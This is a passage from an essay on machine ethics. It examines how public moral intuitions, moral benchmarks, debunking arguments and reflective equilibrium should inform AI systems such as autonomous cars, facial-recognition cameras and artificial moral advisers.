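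A designer who ignores public opinion and follows moral theory still relies on intuitions, but from a smaller and less typical group. Some philosophers, including John Harris, conclude that designers should ignore public opinion. Harris called the Moral Machine experiment "useless" and thinks moral theory should settle how a car behaves. But moral theories conflict, and Savulescu and colleagues point out that most of them rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also swayed by how a question is worded.

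### Benchmarks with human answers as the key

The gap between "is" and "ought" also affects how developers test their models. A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key, and the key to a moral benchmark usually records what a group of annotators thought. Unlike the answers to an arithmetic test, these answers can change with the annotators. Delphi's score of 92.8% therefore measures how often it matched people's labels, not whether those labels were right.

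Anyone who calls such a score moral accuracy is taking a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. If a community's approval makes an act right, the score is valid only for the community that supplied the labels. If acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, the developer needs a reason to believe the annotators are reliable. If moral statements only express attitudes, there are no moral facts for the model's answers to match.

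Suppose there are right answers and the annotators know them in 90% of cases. Scored against the annotators' labels, a model that was always right would get 90%, while a model that copied their mistakes would get 100%. A developer who went by the score would choose the worse model. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) uses slavery to show that the majority can be wrong about ethics. A benchmark written by slaveholders would have given higher scores to models that agreed with them.

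These tests are still useful for finding faults. If a model approves of killing a bear to please a child, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can investigate without settling metaethics. It would help to describe the score as agreement with a particular group of annotators, who in Delphi's case were mostly educated white Americans.

### Explaining an intuition away

One way to decide whether an intuition deserves trust is to find out where it comes from. The philosopher Peter Singer used this approach in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), where he argues that if common moral intuitions are a residue of our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should carry any moral weight. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to the trolley problem, it goes roughly as follows:

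1. People object more to killing someone with their hands than to killing someone by pulling a lever, even when the same number of people live and die.
2. They do so because of an automatic emotional reaction, which evolved when all violence took place at close range.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing is ancient or new.
4. The stronger reaction is therefore no evidence that killing by hand is worse.

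Singer defends the third premise in *Should we trust our moral intuitions?* (2007), where he says that blowing people up with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death. More broadly, he challenges a common argument against utilitarianism, that it clashes with our intuitions about cases like these.

The first premise has good support, although McHugh and colleagues found that using someone's death as a means mattered about twice as much as personal force. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe how our ancestors' emotions evolved. The third is a moral claim, so the argument does not derive an "ought" from psychology alone. Many people would accept this claim, since Cushman and colleagues' volunteers were reluctant to defend the influence of physical contact even when they recognised it in their own answers.

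An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit an intuition. Singer himself describes how a sense of fairness could have evolved from monkeys picking parasites off one another and turning on those that did not return the favour. If every evolved reaction were worthless, people's objections to unfair treatment would be too. Our eyesight also evolved, and we trust it because accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive. To discredit an intuition, a debunker has to show that people would have it whether or not it was correct.

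Singer's view that five deaths are worse than one also looks like an intuition. His account of evolution suggests a defence of it. He argues that natural selection gives us little concern for strangers simply as fellow humans, and if so, evolution does not easily explain why we would count their lives equally. But this only answers the objection that the judgement is a product of evolution, and a person still has to find it convincing in itself.

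Joshua Greene makes a related argument in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014). He compares the emotional reactions in his dual-process model to a camera's automatic settings, and says they work well for the kinds of problem that shaped them. For unfamiliar problems he recommends deliberate reasoning, the manual mode, which he thinks favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* argues that his evidence does not discredit theories based on duties. Even if that criticism succeeds, the advice to be careful with unfamiliar problems can still be right, and judging a similarity threshold is an unfamiliar problem.

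Whether a debunking argument succeeds also depends on what the designer is trying to decide. People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, apparently because they think the algorithm is less motivated by prejudice. That reaction can be reasonable evidence about how much to blame somebody, because blame depends partly on motive. It can still be poor evidence about whether to turn off a face-recognition camera, where motive matters much less, because a false match harms the person misidentified just as much whether or not prejudice was behind it.

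#### Feelings trained by experience

Peter Railton holds that a feeling can reflect what a person has learned. Greene summarizes this as the view that intuition reflects "a lifetime of hard-won experience". Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, add that people can apply a principle so often that it becomes automatic.

This reply works only if the experience included a way to discover mistakes. A guard who stops customers because they look suspicious occasionally finds stolen goods, which confirms his hunches. He never hears about the thieves he ignored, and when a search turns up nothing, he may suspect that the customer hid the goods well. After 20 years, he could be very confident and no more accurate than when he started. Mr Hale knows that each accusation against him is false, so he knows more about false matches than the guard does, though he knows little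 about how many thieves the camera catches.

A designer should therefore ask what a person's reaction has learned from, and discount it if the person could not have discovered an error.

### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers trust intuitions only partly. They use a method that John Rawls outlined in 1951, later known as reflective equilibrium, in which people revise both their judgements about cases and their general principles until they fit together.

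The woman who heard about Robert Dillon might begin with the principle that police need evidence independent of a suspect's face before they act against him. A friend then describes a case in which a child is missing and a camera has just spotted a man who resembles the abductor boarding a train. She wants the police to stop him immediately, but her principle forbids it. She changes it to allow a brief stop, but not an arrest, based on a face search alone. The revised principle fits her judgement about the train and still rules out what happened to Dillon.

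So far, she has only made her own views consistent, which philosophers call a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would also need to consider rival moral theories and relevant facts, such as how often witnesses pick out a lookalike from a line-up. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* reports that committees reviewing medical research in England reason in much this way, although none of the reviewers interviewed described their reasoning in those terms.

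The obvious weakness is that prejudices can be consistent too. The guard could adopt the principle that security staff should follow their hunches, which would fit all his judgements. Rawls tried to prevent this by starting from considered judgements, made by people who are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests involved and try to overcome their biases. Singer does not think this solves the problem, and argues in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005) that moral judgements depend too much on mental shortcuts for reflective equilibrium to be a good test of moral theories. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, by contrast, has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" and considers the apparent alternatives illusory. Scanlon seems right that people have to start from something they find convincing, but this makes it more important to check the starting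 points.

### Testing public attitudes against moral theories

Rawls's method mostly describes one person thinking. Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version, in which policymakers and others look for a fit between the public's attitudes and several moral theories.

Before using people's intuitions to guide a machine, researchers should discard answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions, make sure people understand the issue and have time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. They should also compare people's answers with their behavior. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so.

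The deliberators then compare the remaining attitudes with theories that moral philosophers take seriously. An attitude gains support from each theory consistent with it, but if it conflicts with all or most of the theories, the deliberators dismiss it however popular it is. Unlike in Rawls's method, they do not repeatedly revise the theories, because they aim to agree on a policy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account, allows deliberators to revise either the attitudes or the theories, but notes that it is unclear how they should decide which.

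Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to the Moral Machine's results. People preferred to save women over men, but sex is not a reason to save someone under utilitarian, Kantian or contractualist theories, so the preference should not influence cars. People also preferred to save more lives over fewer. Utilitarians agree because this does the most good. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident, and such people would want the best chance of surviving. A strict Kantian might toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance, but in the study about infants only two of 109 people wanted to do that when the choice was between one life and five. Savulescu and colleagues therefore allow cars to take the number of lives into account.

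#### The comfortable 70%

They did not apply the method to facial recognition, but it could help the town with its survey. Screening might change the result before anybody consulted a theory. The town could accurately describe the camera as right 99.99% of the time for group A and 99.95% for group B, or as making five times as many mistakes with group B as with group A. If many residents are comfortable after the first description and uncomfortable after the second, the 70% partly reflects the wording.

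If the figure holds up, the town has to work out what people are comfortable with, because the survey combined two questions. One is whether to have a camera at all. The other is whether to keep this one, which wrongly flags 5 people from group A and 25 from group B, when the town could buy software that catches just as many wanted people and wrongly flags only 5 from each group.

| Approach | Should the town have a camera? | Should it keep the unequal one? |
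|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, if it prevents more harm than it causes | No, unless avoiding 20 false alerts is worth less than the new software costs |
| Contractualist | Perhaps, if people who did not know their group would accept the risk | No, because those people would want the lower risk |
| Kantian | Perhaps, if it respects everybody it scans | No, because saving money does not justify exposing one group to more false accusations |

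The theories leave the first question open, so the public's wish for a camera should carry considerable weight. Comfort with the unequal software gets almost no support, and the town should disregard it if the replacement is affordable. Savulescu and colleagues also conclude that public opinion should matter more where reasonable theories disagree.

This result depends on which theories the town consults. Savulescu and colleagues mention research showing that people often make the same choices as utilitarians when they imagine not knowing who they will be. If so, the utilitarian and contractualist votes are not fully independent, and counting them as two against one Kantian exaggerates the agreement. The method works best for attitudes that nearly every theory rejects. It helps much less with close disputes, which Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready way to resolve.

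### First and later judgements

When the woman changes her mind about an arrest, a designer has to decide which answer to use. Her first answer may reflect a distinction she cannot name, such as the one between harming a man as a means and harming him as a side effect, and she gave it before anyone argued with her. In a study by Royzman and colleagues, students abandoned reasons they still believed because an interviewer pressed them, so a later judgement is not always better considered.

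A person's later answer may draw on more facts and comparisons than her first, and it is the one she is prepared to defend. For example, a designer who used only the first answers from the kidney interviews would ignore the thinking that led some participants to change their minds about which features mattered.

When a participant changes her mind about a case, the reason matters. If she has learned a new fact or noticed that she excused the same conduct in another case, the designer should use the later judgement. If she has only picked up the interviewer's vocabulary, the earlier one is safer. Often there will be no explanation, because people frequently change their answers to close choices without learning anything new. The designer could then record her as undecided.

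### The affected few and the many

People harmed by a system often know things that others get wrong. For example, a majority that favours infants without disabilities may be relying on a factual mistake. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. The people harmed are also a minority who will usually lose an ordinary vote, a danger John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority.

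But a station camera affects more people than those it wrongly flags. It may protect passengers from a violent man on the watchlist, and some of those passengers have been victims before. Someone jailed overnight because of a false match can describe what that was like, but has no special knowledge of how many assaults the camera prevents. Savulescu and colleagues also think an intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased, which is a reason to ask a wide range of people.

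A reasonable compromise is to ask the two groups different questions. People who have experienced false matches would say what the harms are and which protections everyone should have, such as a chance to answer before a search. The wider public would then choose between systems that provide those protections. This could still go wrong if the town consulted only the affected people who were easiest to find.

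### Averages and visible disagreement

A camera needs one threshold, so somebody has to combine many opinions into a single setting. Averaging is sensible when people are estimating roughly the same thing and their errors cancel out. If relatives of elderly people differ by a few minutes about how long a care system should wait to respond after a fall, the average is probably a good choice.

Averaging people's intuitions works badly when they disagree. If half of a town wants no camera and the other half wants to scan everybody, the average would be a camera that scans every second passenger, which nobody wants. A worldwide average of people's answers to the Moral Machine would also hide regional differences. In Eastern countries, for instance, people cared more about sparing those who obeyed the law than about sparing the young.

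Votes can hide people's reasons as well as their disagreements. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu criticise referendums because the results are often too coarse to show why people prefer what they do. For example, if a council knew why residents had voted against a camera, it might find that many would accept one that deleted the photos immediately.

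Letting people choose their own settings would avoid having to combine opinions, but it only suits decisions that mainly affect the user, such as how often a care robot reminds somebody to drink. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine's researchers, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. Yet they rated their willingness to buy a car at 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them, and 50 if it would protect them and their families. If all drivers chose for themselves, they could end up with roads that most of them thought were worse.

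The town can choose one setting for a shared machine and publish how opinion divided and why. This takes more work than reporting an average, and the losing side may find little comfort in having its objection published. But officials would know from the record what to reconsider if the camera began to make more mistakes.

### Machines without a conscience

Even perfect data about good moral judgements might not be enough to make a machine moral. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

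Most readers will feel that Adam has avoided a decision he should have faced, but they wouldn't think less of him for using an app to calculate the interest on his mortgage. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that anybody could do the calculation for him, whereas a moral decision belongs to a particular person. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, and he can't pass it on to the app. Sparrow also thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. Advice that is wise from a woman who has faced a similar choice can be empty from somebody who has never had to think about one. A machine has no such life experience and cannot feel remorse, so in his view it can neither give wise advice nor act ethically.

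Bridewell and colleagues have a similar worry about conscience, which they think both guides people toward what is right and motivates them to spend longer on decisions that matter. They think software might be able to provide the guidance, but are much less sure about the motivation. Handing a weighty decision to a machine that feels nothing about it "seems like cheating" to them.

These are good reasons not to call a camera moral, but it might still be able to behave acceptably. Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. A designer can work on those differences without claiming that the machine is a moral agent. Bridewell and colleagues suggest a two-level program, where the first level ranks the options and the second checks them against explicit norms. In a face search, the first level might rank Dillon's photo highly,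 and the second might refuse to release his name because the surveillance photo was too grainy.

A conscience also does not guarantee good conduct. If the ACLU's account of Dillon's case is right, police officers, who presumably had consciences, applied for a warrant without telling the court about evidence in his favour. A program that felt nothing but automatically attached such evidence to every application would have treated him better in that respect.

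Sparrow's argument is stronger against people who try to blame the machine. If a camera cannot be responsible for a wrongful arrest, then its designers or users must be, even in situations they did not foresee. He concludes that when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. A town that installs a camera should at least name who will be responsible for its mistakes.

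### An adviser for people who still decide

Alternatively, software could advise people and leave the decision to them. The artificial moral adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would learn a user's principles, partly by asking questions, then gather the relevant facts and rank the options. Somebody who cared about animals could ask it which eggs to buy. People often fail to live up to their own standards because they lack the time or information, and software could help with both.

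Emotions help people notice morally important features of a situation and make quick judgements when they can't work everything out. Giubilini and Savulescu believe that software could eventually do these two things more reliably and with less prejudice. They concede that software could not replace the feeling of approval that some philosophers consider part of believing that an act is right.

The adviser could also help users reach reflective equilibrium. If a utilitarian learned that her principles required her to give away half of her income, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that she was not a utilitarian. This adviser would show Adam what followed from his own views, whereas his app told him what a panel of experts would do. Sparrow would still object if Adam obeyed the adviser without thinking, but accepts that information about moral theories can help people frame a decision.

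Prejudiced people could use the adviser to apply their prejudices more efficiently. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that experts build in basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. Those limits would not stop a guard from using the adviser to watch young black men more closely. Stricter limits would require someone to decide whose moral views the software should enforce.

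*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) presents a moral advisor built from several language models. It works through 20 steps and records where intuitions conflict with principles and what reasons support each option. Its designers claim only that a person can inspect and challenge its reasons, not that it finds moral truth.

Such a record could help a police officer preparing a warrant application. The adviser might point out that the only witness had made the identification from a line-up that included a lookalike, and that licence-plate readers had not recorded the suspect's car near the restaurant. The officer would still have to decide whether to apply, but could not later claim to have overlooked the licence-plate evidence.
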